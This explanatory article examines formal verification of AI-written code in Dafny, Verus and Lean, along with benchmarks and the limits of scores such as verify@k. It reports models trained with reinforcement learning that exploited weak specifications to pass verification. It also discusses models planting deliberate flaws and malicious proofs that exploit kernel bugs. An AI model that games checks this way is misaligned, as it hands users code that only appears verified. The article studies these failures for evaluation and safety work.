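# verify@k: measuring how often AI-generated code is formally verified, and what the score leaves out

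## What it means to verify AI-written code

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking the proof. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing checks only the inputs that are run. The method is decades old and has been used where errors can do serious damage. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) cites Airbus, which adopted a C compiler that its developers had proved correct, and Chrome and Android, which both use verified cryptographic code. Elsewhere verification stayed rare, mostly because experts had to write the proofs by hand.

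Language models produce code faster than people can review it, which makes a mechanical check more attractive. They can also write proofs, which makes the check practical.

### A verified method, line by line

A program written for verification has three parts. The implementation is the code that runs. The specification defines what the code must achieve, but not how. Proof annotations are facts that help the verifier (the program that checks the proof) show that the implementation meets the specification, and they don't affect what the code does.

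All three parts appear in a short example that Misu and colleagues use, a method that finds the smallest number in an array. It is written in Dafny, a language that combines ordinary programming with built-in verification. The comments here show which part each line belongs to.

```dafny
method FindSmallest(s: array<int>) returns (min: int)
  requires s.Length > 0                                  // specification
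  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < s.Length ==> min <= s[k]  // specification
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < s.Length && min == s[k]   // specification
{
  min := s[0];                                           // implementation
  for i := 1 to s.Length                                 // implementation
    invariant 0 <= i <= s.Length                         // proof annotation
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> min <= s[k]     // proof annotation
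    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && min == s[k]      // proof annotation
  {
    if s[i] < min { min := s[i]; }                       // implementation
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, something that must hold before the method runs. It rules out an empty array, which has no smallest element and would make the first statement fail when it reads `s[0]`. Dafny rejects any program in which an array access might be out of bounds, so the method would not verify without this line. Wherever other code calls `FindSmallest`, Dafny requires a proof that the array is not empty.

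The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold when the method finishes. The first requires `min` to be no greater than any element (`==>` means "implies"). On its own it would be too weak, because a method that returned −100 for [1, 2, 3] would satisfy it. The second requires `min` to equal some element of the array. This would also be too weak on its own, because a method that always returned `s[0]` would satisfy it. Together they allow exactly one answer for each array.

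The loop needs its own annotations because Dafny cannot determine in advance how many times it will run. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the loop begins and true again after every pass. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the official guide, explains that the verifier proves those two things separately, which amounts to a proof by induction. The second and third invariants in `FindSmallest` are the postconditions restricted to the part of the array examined so far. Together they state that `min` is the smallest of the first `i` elements. This is true at the start, when `i` is 1 and `min` is `s[0]`, and each pass compares one more element and keeps it true. When the loop ends, `i` equals `s.Length`, so the two invariants are equivalent to the two postconditions. The first invariant only keeps `i` within the array. Dafny's `for` loop ensures this automatically, but in a `while`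 loop the programmer would have to state it.

Misu and colleagues count six lines of annotation for five lines of method body, and this is about as easy as verification gets.

### How Dafny and Verus check it

When a user runs the verifier on this file, Dafny first translates the method into a simpler intermediate language. It then generates verification conditions from the translation. These are logical formulas that, if all true, imply that the code meets its specification. One of them covers a pass through the loop in which the new element is smaller than the current minimum. The condition is that if `min` is at most `s[k]` for every `k` below `i`, and `s[i]` is less than `min`, then `s[i]` is at most `s[k]` for every `k` below `i + 1`. Other conditions cover a pass in which `min` stays the same, the entry to the loop, the exit from it, and the safety of each array access.

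Dafny then passes the conditions to Z3, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which works on logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects. In effect, Z3 searches for values that would make a condition false. If it shows that no such values exist, the condition holds for arrays of every length and content. If it shows this for all the conditions, Dafny reports no errors and the program is verified.

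Dafny accepts code only when it can prove that the code meets its specification, so it sometimes rejects correct code. According to Dafny's guide, the two main causes of an error are that the code conflicts with the specification or that the verifier cannot prove something that is true. For example, if the third invariant is deleted from `FindSmallest`, the code still finds the smallest element every time, but Dafny rejects it because the remaining invariants don't connect the loop to the second postcondition.

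Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a language used for operating systems and other low-level software. The programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants in Rust's own syntax, and Verus turns them into verification conditions for Z3 (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023). It erases specifications and proofs before compilation, so they add no overhead when the program runs. A Verus proof often has to establish more than a Dafny proof. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer of any size, but executable Rust uses fixed-width integers, and a Verus proof has to show that they never overflow. In the paper's Fibonacci example, the precondition allows only inputs whose result fits in 64 bits, and the programmer has to prove by induction that the sequence never decreases, because Z3 cannot find that proof itself.

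### Lean and its kernel

In Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, the programmer instead defines a program, states a theorem about it, and writes out the proof. For a Lean version of `FindSmallest`, the theorem could assume that the array is non-empty and conclude that the two postconditions hold. The reasoning about the loop would become an explicit induction.

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that carry out a step such as splitting a problem into cases. Each tactic produces a proof term, a full record of the step in Lean's core logic. The kernel, a small program that does nothing but check proof terms, then checks it. According to *The Lean Language Reference*, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel still has to accept what the tactic produced. Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust more software,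 because they rely on the translation into verification conditions and on Z3, which is a large and complicated program.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the matter, criticizes solver-based tools in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). De Moura argues that a solver that returns only pass or fail gives a model little to learn from, and that proofs that depend on a solver's heuristics can break when the solver changes or when someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, who like Dafny, report a similar problem in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026). They found that a program could fail to verify as a whole even when Dafny accepted each of its proof obligations in isolation.

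Lean's drawback is how much proof someone has to write. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages, with matching specifications. With up to 15 rounds of correction, Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in Verus and Lean, at 11.7%, so the gap between those two depends on the model. Matching the specifications also made some of them awkward for Lean, and newer models have since replaced both models. Even so, the gaps are wide enough that a verification rate means little unless the verifier is named.

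### An untrusted writer and a trusted checker

The argument for this route to safer AI code is that checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes ingenuity and a great deal of computation. It therefore does not matter who or what wrote the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a process in which a person writes the formal specification, an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the person runs a small proof checker on the result. Nobody needs to understand the model or believe that it is competent or honest.

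Formal verification interests people who work on AI safety because the same check applies whether a model made a mistake or planted a flaw on purpose. Testing offers weaker protection against deliberate flaws, because a capable adversary who knows the tests can write a bug that they miss. The chapter on validating proofs in Lean's documentation distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. It also describes a stricter procedure for high-risk cases, which involves writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment, building the submitted proof inside a sandbox, and confirming that it proves exactly that statement.

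Tests can miss errors even when they cover all of the code. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2010) gives an example in C that computes `x/y` when `x < y` and `y/x` otherwise. Two tests, with (x, y) set to (4, 2) and (8, 16), execute every line and take every branch. Both divisions can still fail, on (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A tester would soon spot this in one line of code, but in a large program nobody can be sure they have thought of every such case. A proof that the program never divides by zero has to deal with all of them.

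Verification shifts the need for trust from the code to the checker and the specification. Checkers are very reliable but not infallible. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, either of which would have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. A researcher had found one with the help of an AI model, and the other defeated even the stricter procedure. The specification also has to be right. The one for `FindSmallest` doesn't cover empty arrays, speed, or whether the smallest element was what the user wanted. Klein and colleagues write that their proof serves to "take 7500 lines of C code out of the equation", which leaves the specification and the assumptions for humans to analyze.

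### What proofs used to cost

The verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the standard example of why so few people formally verified code. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, or about 20 including the tools and libraries that the team had to build first. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, which Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project, puts at roughly 3,500 printed pages.

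Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified a different kernel, xv6, in 102 days. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code helped them write the proofs, about 1.6 million lines for Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Rocq checks the proofs, so the two researchers did not have to inspect them. They still designed the overall plan, worked closely on the intermediate specifications, and wrote instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as the text of their paper.

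The same shift has occurred with smaller programs. Wesselink and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms in Dafny, many of them within hours to a few days; a person reviewed and locked each specification before the proof work began. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested the annotation step alone on DafnyBench, a set of 782 verified programs with their invariants and assertions removed. The system returned Dafny's errors to the model for up to 20 attempts and restored enough annotations for 92.7% of the programs to verify. The 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark had reached 68%. For existing software, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

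Verification results are usually reported as a single percentage, such as verify@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes the verifier. This score counts a program with a demanding specification the same as one whose specification is so weak that almost any code would satisfy it (vacuous verification). Someone deciding whether to rely on the code therefore can't tell from "X% verified" alone how demanding the specifications were.

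## Choosing what the model is given and what it must write

A verification rate also depends on how much of the program the model had to write. "Verified code generation" covers three settings, which `FindSmallest` can illustrate. In the first, the model receives the whole method except for the three invariants and must restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the method. In the second, it receives the signature and the `requires` and `ensures` lines, and writes the loop and the invariants. In the third, it receives only a request such as "return the smallest number in an array" and writes everything, so it must also decide how to handle empty arrays. *P$^{3}$* (2026), a paper on planning code and proof together, sorts existing benchmarks in the same way.

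### Adding annotations to finished code

DafnyBench (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the usual benchmark for the first setting. Of its 782 programs, 556 come from public GitHub repositories, 62 come from Clover, an earlier benchmark of textbook programs, and 164 are Dafny versions of short Python exercises. The programs given to the model do not mark where annotations were deleted. An answer counts if Dafny accepts the program and the model has kept all the preconditions and postconditions and left verification on.

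The 68% from 2024 was the score of Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, with up to ten attempts per program. This overstates the model's contribution, because Dafny accepts 26.9% of the programs with no annotations. If Claude passed all of those, it solved about 56% of the programs that needed annotations. Anyone who reuses DafnyBench should report the no-model baseline next to the score.

Two later results, 96% in 2025 and 92.7% in 2026, are not directly comparable because the first combines several models and the second comes from one. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) reran DafnyBench with its original prompts and rules and ten attempts per program, but allowed about twice as much output per attempt. Their 96% is the share of programs that at least one model solved, and some of the models ran on only a sample of the programs. The best single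 model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89.2%. Breen and colleagues obtained AxDafny's 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same programs and under essentially the same rules, but with up to 20 attempts.

So the tasks and rules match, but the budgets differ. The closest comparison is 89.2% with 92.7%, and the extra attempts may explain part of the difference. Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, but they leave out the 89.2% result. Including it would cut the lead to 3.5 points. Either way, DafnyBench has little room left to separate current models.

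### Writing code and proof from a specification

Bursuc and colleagues call the second setting "vericoding". Their benchmark is the largest for it, with 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The sources include Python programming problems, the documentation of the numerical library NumPy, cryptographic arithmetic, and older verification benchmarks, including DafnyBench. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. Checks on compilation, formatting and quality left 10,868 tasks. More than a third of these are Lean tasks from a single source with weaker specifications. The paper scores them separately, so its headline figure for Lean is based on 2,361 tasks.

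The model had five attempts on most tasks and received the verifier's errors after each failure. In the second setting, it could also rewrite its implementation between attempts to make the proof easier, so this setting is not always harder than the first, where the model has to prove the code it is given.

The headline results, from September 2025, are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These again count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1, at 67.5%. GPT-5 was the best in both Verus, at 30.9%, and Lean, at 17.9%.

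The Lean figure is out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, of which GPT-5 had solved 22.5%. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under nearly the same procedure, with reasoning switched off. It solved 60.3% when it could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts, search Lean's mathematical library, and make ten calls per task instead of five. Both GPT-5.4 runs used the same tasks, so most of the low score came from how the evaluation was set up.

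### Starting from a description

Most benchmarks give the model the specification. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, only two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, cover the whole process from a description to verified code.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 Lean tasks. Human-written Dafny programs were translated to make 108 of them, and the other 81 are harder problems that students in a program verification course took from sites such as LeetCode. Each task has a description, reference code, a reference specification and tests, so an evaluator can test code, specification and proof separately or in combination. With one attempt at each part, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for 3.6%.

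Later work has used the same 189 tasks in other settings. In its May 2026 run, which included these tasks, GPT-5.4 was given the specifications and wrote code and proof for 60.3% of them. Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic's announcement that its prover, Aristotle, reached 96.8% on VERINA's proof generation. The VERINA scores of 3.6%, 60.3% and 96.8% don't measure steady progress on one problem, because the models had to write different things and had different budgets.

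VeriContest is larger and uses Rust with Verus. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, took 722 problems from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces, two programming-contest sites, and supplied each with a specification that experts had reviewed, a solution that the site had accepted, and a proof. The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, had these success rates with one attempt:

- 97.5% for writing code from the description
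- 57.2% for writing the specification from the description
- 13.8% for proving given code against a given specification
- 6.8% for writing all three from the description

The last figure is close to 7.7%, the product of the other three. An answer in the full setting counts only if the code passes its tests and the specification passes a separate check for correctness. Without the specification check, the score would mean very little, because a model that writes its own specification can write one that is trivial to prove.

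Proof was the obvious bottleneck in May but no longer was by October. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Verus accepted its proofs for 18 problems on the first attempt and for 49 within ten attempts. The researchers also translated the code and specifications of all 1,007 problems in an earlier release into Lean, where agents running the same model proved every one. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. They work for Asymptotic, which developed the prover, but Lean's kernel checked each proof. They did not rerun the parts that involve writing a specification, so the 6.8% still comes from a single attempt by a May 2026 model and is probably well below what current models can do.

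VeriContest also shows why a report should state the benchmark's version. GPT-5.5 scored 48.3% on writing specifications in the earlier release, whose main set had 946 problems, and scores 57.2% in the current release.

An evaluator who gives the model a specification must also decide whether to include the description. GPT-5.5's rate for correct code on VeriContest was 77.4% from the specification alone, 84.5% from both, and 97.5% from the description alone. Xie and colleagues found that models often copied types that exist only in specifications, such as `int` and `nat`, into the executable code, which then failed to compile. Bursuc and colleagues added descriptions to the specifications for the Dafny and Verus versions of VERINA's tasks and found no significant improvement. Their models had five attempts and could fix errors like the copied types, whereas Xie and colleagues allowed one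 attempt. The effect of adding the description seems to depend on the number of attempts, so an evaluator should make the same choice for every model and report it.

### How much of the gap comes from the language

The vericoding totals for the three languages are 82%, 44% and 27%. The mix of sources is almost the same in each language, so it cannot explain much of the gap. The ranking is less clear, though, when the results are broken down by source. The table shows the share of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved.

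| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS (Python problems) | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumPy, specifications in "triple" format | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| VerifiedCogen (Rust programs) | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval (Python problems) | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| BigNum (large-number arithmetic) | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
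| NumPy, simple format | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| All sources | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

Dafny scores highest in every row. Verus and Lean are level on two of the larger sources, and Lean is ahead on two small ones. Much of Lean's deficit comes from the NumPy tasks in triple format, whose Lean versions rely on a feature that was new at the time and that models had probably seen little of. Without that source, Verus scores about 40% and Lean about 33%.

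The specifications can differ even within a row. For HumanEval, the Lean specifications come from CLEVER, whereas language models produced the Dafny and Verus ones from Python. The 93% and the 8% were therefore measured on different specifications for similar problems. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions and judged that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

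AlgoVeri removes most of these differences because its specifications match across the three languages. Six of the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested still did best in Dafny when each had one run with repairs, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% of the tasks there. The order of Verus and Lean is much less stable. GPT-5.3 Codex tied in the two languages when counting only solutions that another language model judged to implement the requested algorithm without cheating. When counting all solutions the verifier accepted, GPT-5.3 Codex did better in Lean (23.4%) than in Verus (14.3%).

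The choice of tasks matters about as much as the language. AlgoVeri includes problems such as inserting into a red-black tree, which requires proving that the whole tree stays balanced. Its Dafny scores are far below the vericoding ones. Breen and colleagues found a similar spread on 250 contest problems in Dafny, where their system verified 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

Models do worse in some languages partly because they have had less practice with them. Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors of Gemini-3 Flash and found that in Dafny the model soon got past syntax errors and worked on the proof. In Verus it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds of repair, and in Lean it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Better models and a library search can fix such problems, which is consistent with the jump to 60.3% on the vericoding tasks in Lean. The complete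 set of Lean proofs for VeriContest is further evidence, although the agents there received finished code and worked examples. It would be a mistake to cite the 2025 ranking as a fact about today's models. A fair comparison of two languages needs the same problems, equally strong specifications, the same model and the same budget, and AlgoVeri is the only one of these benchmarks designed for it.

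### Public answers and missing tasks

Most of the DafnyBench programs were already on GitHub by the end of 2023, complete with the annotations that the benchmark deletes. A model trained on those repositories may remember an annotation instead of working it out, which Loughridge and colleagues list as a limitation. Bursuc and colleagues describe 6,174 of their specifications as new and unseen. The formal text was new, but the count includes translations from other benchmarks, and many of the underlying problems had been public for years.

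The same doubt applies to VeriContest. Its Verus proofs have been public since May 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer, so Serbanuta and colleagues cannot rule out that the model had seen some of the proofs for the 50 problems it attempted in Verus. Their Lean results are better evidence because nobody had published Lean proofs for these problems, but a model could still remember the key idea from a Verus proof. For a problem about reversing the digits of an integer, the agent's Lean proof used essentially the same invariant as the published Verus proof, which the agent had not been given. The model may have remembered the invariant, or it may just be the natural one for that loop. Translating a benchmark into another language therefore reduces the risk of recall but doesn't remove it. Problems written after the model's training data ends are safer, and an evaluator who has to use older ones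 should at least report when the problems were written and when the training data ends.

Benchmark builders also affect the score when they filter out tasks they cannot handle. Xie and colleagues screened 3,106 LeetCode problems and kept 722. They dropped problems that needed complex data structures or features Verus does not support, and then any problem that remained unverified after a coding agent had worked on it for 20 minutes and a human expert for another 20. Hard problems made up 23.7% of the LeetCode problems before filtering and 8.4% after. GPT-5.5's proof rate was 16.7% on the easy LeetCode problems and 6.6% on the hard ones, so its overall score almost certainly overstates how well it would do on contest problems in general.

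Removing faulty tasks can lower a score. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, rewarding them when the verifier accepted their answers. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks and trained again, this time giving the model the verifier's errors, and the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in more than the filter, but 31.1% is the more believable result. The rerun of the 423 Lean tasks similarly left out the sources whose specifications came from machine translation of informal text or, in part, from scraped GitHub files. There was good reason to drop them, but the rerun's 60.3% is therefore not comparable with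 the original 27%.

An evaluator who filters tasks should report how many candidate tasks they started with, how many they removed and why, and the score on the full set if one exists.

The next table sets out what a high score can support in each setting, with a recent result for scale.

| The model receives | The model writes | Recent result | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and specification | Proof annotations, or a Lean proof | 92.7% of DafnyBench (Gemini 3.1 Pro, June 2026); all 1,007 VeriContest problems in Lean (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) | The model can prove that existing code of this kind meets specifications that someone else wrote. |
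| Specification | Code and proof | 60.3% of 423 vericoding tasks in Lean (GPT-5.4, May 2026) | The model can write code that meets a specification someone else wrote. The code may be slow, or wrong wherever the specification is weak. |
| Description | Specification, code and proof | 6.8% of VeriContest (GPT-5.5, one attempt, May 2026) | The model can turn a request into verified code, but only if the evaluator checked the specifications separately. |

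## Deciding what counts as success: compiled, tested or verified

An attempt can fail before the verifier tries to prove anything. The text may not be valid Dafny, or it may call a function that does not exist. An evaluator who records only "verified" and "not verified" groups such an attempt with a correct program that lacks one loop invariant.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome of an attempt | What it rules out | What remains open |
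|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | Any further check, because the text breaks the language's grammar | Whether the algorithm was sound |
| Parses but fails type checking | Syntax errors | Whether the algorithm was sound; the code uses an unknown name or a wrong type and cannot run |
| Compiles | Syntax and type errors | Everything about what the code computes |
| Passes the given tests | Wrong answers on inputs the model has seen | All other inputs; the model may have written the expected answers into the code |
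| Passes hidden tests | Wrong answers on inputs the model has not seen | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Verifier accepts it | Any violation of the specification, on every input it allows | Whatever the specification omits or gets wrong |

The first three outcomes come in order, since code has to parse before a type checker can examine it. Testing and verification both require code that type-checks, but neither requires the other. By default, Dafny verifies a program before building it, so an evaluator who wants test results for code the verifier rejects has to turn verification off.

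Compiling a Lean file also checks any proofs in it. But a file with a missing proof still compiles if `sorry` stands in for the proof, because `sorry` produces only a warning. Evaluators therefore have to require that the file compiles and contains no `sorry`, and state whether "compiles" refers to a file with the proof or without it.

### When tests and the verifier disagree

This Dafny method returns the largest number in an array:

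```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];                                         // starting value
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m   // invariant
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

Suppose two tests check that [3, 1, 2] gives 3 and [−5, −2] gives −2. Changing the starting value and deleting the invariant, separately or together, produces a program for every combination of results.

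| | Passes both tests | Fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| **Dafny accepts** | `m := a[0];` with the invariant | `m := 0;` with the invariant |
| **Dafny rejects** | `m := a[0];` without the invariant | `m := 0;` without the invariant |

The accepted program that starts from 0 returns 0 for [−5, −2]. That is the wrong maximum, but it satisfies the postcondition, which only requires `m` to be at least as large as every element. Dafny would reject the program if a second postcondition, like the one in `FindSmallest`, required `m` to equal some element. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same function in Verus as an example but calls it `upper_bound`, and the function does return a correct upper bound.

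The rejected program that starts from `a[0]` finds the maximum of every non-empty array. It fails verification only because the invariant is missing, as `FindSmallest` did without its third invariant. Correct code often fails verification for lack of a proof. When GPT-5.5 tried to prove VeriContest solutions correct that the contest sites had already accepted, it succeeded on about 14% at the first attempt.

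Dafny reports the same kind of error for both rejected programs. Other verifiers have this problem too. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes a tool that separates syntax and type errors from proof failures, but a proof failure can still mean either a false statement or a missing annotation. The tool sometimes supplies a counterexample, which distinguishes the two cases. Otherwise, running the tests on rejected code takes little effort and can find some of the programs that are wrong.

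Code that the verifier accepts can also fail a test when its specification is right. Fedchin, in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, points out that the compilers from Dafny to other languages are unverified, and that many programs call external libraries whose specifications nobody has proved. The toolkit therefore tests the compiled program.

### Three scores from the same attempts

compile@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts compiles. The calculation is the same as for pass@k and verify@k, and only the definition of a successful attempt changes. *SolContractEval* (2025), a benchmark for blockchain programs, gives one formula for both compile@k and pass@k. The name varies: *ParEval-Repo* (2025) uses build@k, and *CoderUJB* (2024) has separate scores for passing a syntax check and for compiling.

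In this invented example, a model makes two attempts at each of five tasks.

| Task | First attempt | Second attempt | Compiles | Passes tests | Verified | Both in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted, passes tests | does not parse | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | accepted, fails tests | rejected, passes tests | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | rejected, passes tests | rejected, fails tests | yes | yes | no | no |
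| 4 | rejected, fails tests | type error | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | does not parse | does not parse | no | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

compile@2 is 80%, pass@2 is 60% and verify@2 is 40%. On the same attempts, compile@k can never be lower than the other two, because code has to compile before it can pass a test or a proof check. pass@k and verify@k have no fixed order.

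Task 2 counts towards both pass@2 and verify@2, although neither attempt both passes the tests and is verified. Someone who needs code with both properties should report a separate score that counts only attempts with both, because it cannot be calculated from pass@k and verify@k.

### How much of a low score is syntax

The gap between compile@k and verify@k helps explain a low verification rate. If few attempts compile, the rate mostly reflects how well the model can write valid code in the language.

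An early Dafny study shows how large this effect can be. Misu and colleagues gave 178 basic programming problems to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, with up to five attempts at each. With the simplest prompt, little more than the problem description, GPT-4 produced an accepted method for 104 problems, though many of these had no postconditions. Of its 73 unverified methods, 51 had parse errors and 14 had type errors, so only about eight reached the proof stage.

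A longer prompt with worked Dafny examples raised GPT-4's score only from 58% to 64%, but it greatly changed the kinds of failure. Of the 61 methods still unverified, 16 had parse errors and 15 had type errors. Another 23 had violated loop invariants and 13 had unproved postconditions, with some methods counted under both. The examples helped PaLM-2 more, raising its score from zero to 29%. Under the plain prompt, all 176 of its unverified methods had parse errors, so the zero didn't show whether PaLM-2 could write a proof.

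The researchers used Dafny 4.0.0, which had just come out and was not fully compatible with earlier versions. It was probably missing from both models' training data, and the prompts did not say which version to use, so some code that failed may have been valid in an older version.

These 2023 results describe outdated models, but unfamiliar verifiers still cause similar problems. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to add what was missing from 303 C functions so that VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly, would accept them. The models preserved the code's behavior in 91% of cases, but VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the functions. The researchers traced 94% of the errors to gaps in knowledge specific to this kind of verifier, including its syntax and its rules for reasoning about memory,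 rather than to general logic.

### CLEVER: compiled against certified

In Lean, the best-known example of the gap between compiling and verifying comes from Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*. The benchmark has 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The model starts from a description in English and has to produce four things:

1. a formal specification
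2. a proof that this specification is equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person
3. an implementation
4. a proof that the implementation satisfies the reference

A task counts as solved only if Lean accepts both proofs. The second proof uses the reference specification instead of the model's own, so a model that misreads the description can still get credit for the implementation stage. The references are written as logical statements that Lean cannot execute directly, so a model cannot copy the specification and submit it as code.

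Thakur and colleagues tested four models, two of them also with a proof-search agent called COPRA, under a time limit for each problem. The ranges below cover all six configurations.

| | Compiled | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 71–87% | 0.6–1.9% |
| Implementation | 61–83% | 0.6–8.7% |
| Whole task | – | 0–0.6% |

The best result for the whole task was one problem solved out of 161, and that problem asked for the sum of two integers. Part of the reason is that problems whose specifications were easy to certify often had implementations that were hard to certify, and vice versa.

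According to the paper's text, an implementation had to pass example tests from the original exercises to count as "compiled", but the caption of the results table mentions only syntax and types. If the text is right, the 61–83% is closer to a pass rate on those tests and should not be compared with another benchmark's compile@k.

Thakur and colleagues left tests out of CLEVER's main success criterion because tests cover only some inputs and cannot guarantee that a program is correct. That is a good reason not to accept tests in place of a proof, but a weaker reason to leave them out altogether, because a proof shows only that the program meets the reference specification, which may itself be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* found arguably wrong references for 80 of the 161 problems, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every one of these findings. In the same audit, Claude Opus 4.6 proved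 104 implementations correct against the references, 34 of them against faulty ones. Tests written independently of the references might have exposed some of these cases, although tests can be wrong too, and the audit had to correct a few.

In the audit, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, working as agents with Lean tools, wrote specifications that compiled for every problem, so the compilation rate no longer separates good models from weaker ones. The best end-to-end result under CLEVER's own criterion rose from 1 to 59 of 161 problems, but the newer systems had better tools and more time as well as better models. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 62.1% on a version of CLEVER with problems translated into another programming style and some specifications repaired, but that figure covers only code and proof.

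### Timeouts and unstable verdicts

In the early Dafny study, only one of GPT-4's 73 unverified methods failed because the verifier timed out. Timeouts matter more for models whose code usually compiles, since more of their attempts reach the solver.

Z3 may return "unknown" or reach its time limit without proving a condition or finding a counterexample. Verifiers treat both results as failures, although the condition may be true. By default, Dafny reports only which definition timed out, but it can also check assertions in separate batches to show which batch timed out.

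The time limit alone can change a success rate by many percentage points. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 conditions from Verus projects. Z3, when set to record its proofs, solved 82.7% within 10 seconds and 97.7% within 60. cvc5 solved 90.5% and 95.3%, so it did better than Z3 at the shorter limit and worse at the longer one. All the conditions came from projects that people had already verified, so a solver's failure here is not evidence of a fault in the code.

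Changes that don't affect a program's meaning can also change whether it verifies. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, took 17,043 conditions from six verification projects and made altered copies of each by renaming symbols, reordering statements or changing the solver's random seed. With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the conditions were unstable, meaning roughly that the solver proved some copies but not others, and the share reached 5.0% in one project. Upgrading the solver often increased instability.

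The verifier rejects a program if even one condition is unproved, so a few percent of unstable conditions can affect a larger share of programs. If 2.6% of conditions were unstable, independently of one another, a program with ten conditions would have a 23% chance of containing at least one. Real failures probably cluster in difficult programs, so this is only a rough guide. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found that conditions that take longer to solve also tend to vary more in solving time, relative to their average. Their conditions came from other kinds of program analysis and from a solver competition, but if the same pattern holds in Dafny or Verus, verdicts would be least reliable on the hardest tasks.

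The instability comes from how solvers search. At each step, Z3 uses rules of thumb to choose among many available facts. A new name or a different order can change those choices, and irrelevant facts add more wrong options. In a later study, *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attributed 78% of the instability to irrelevant facts.

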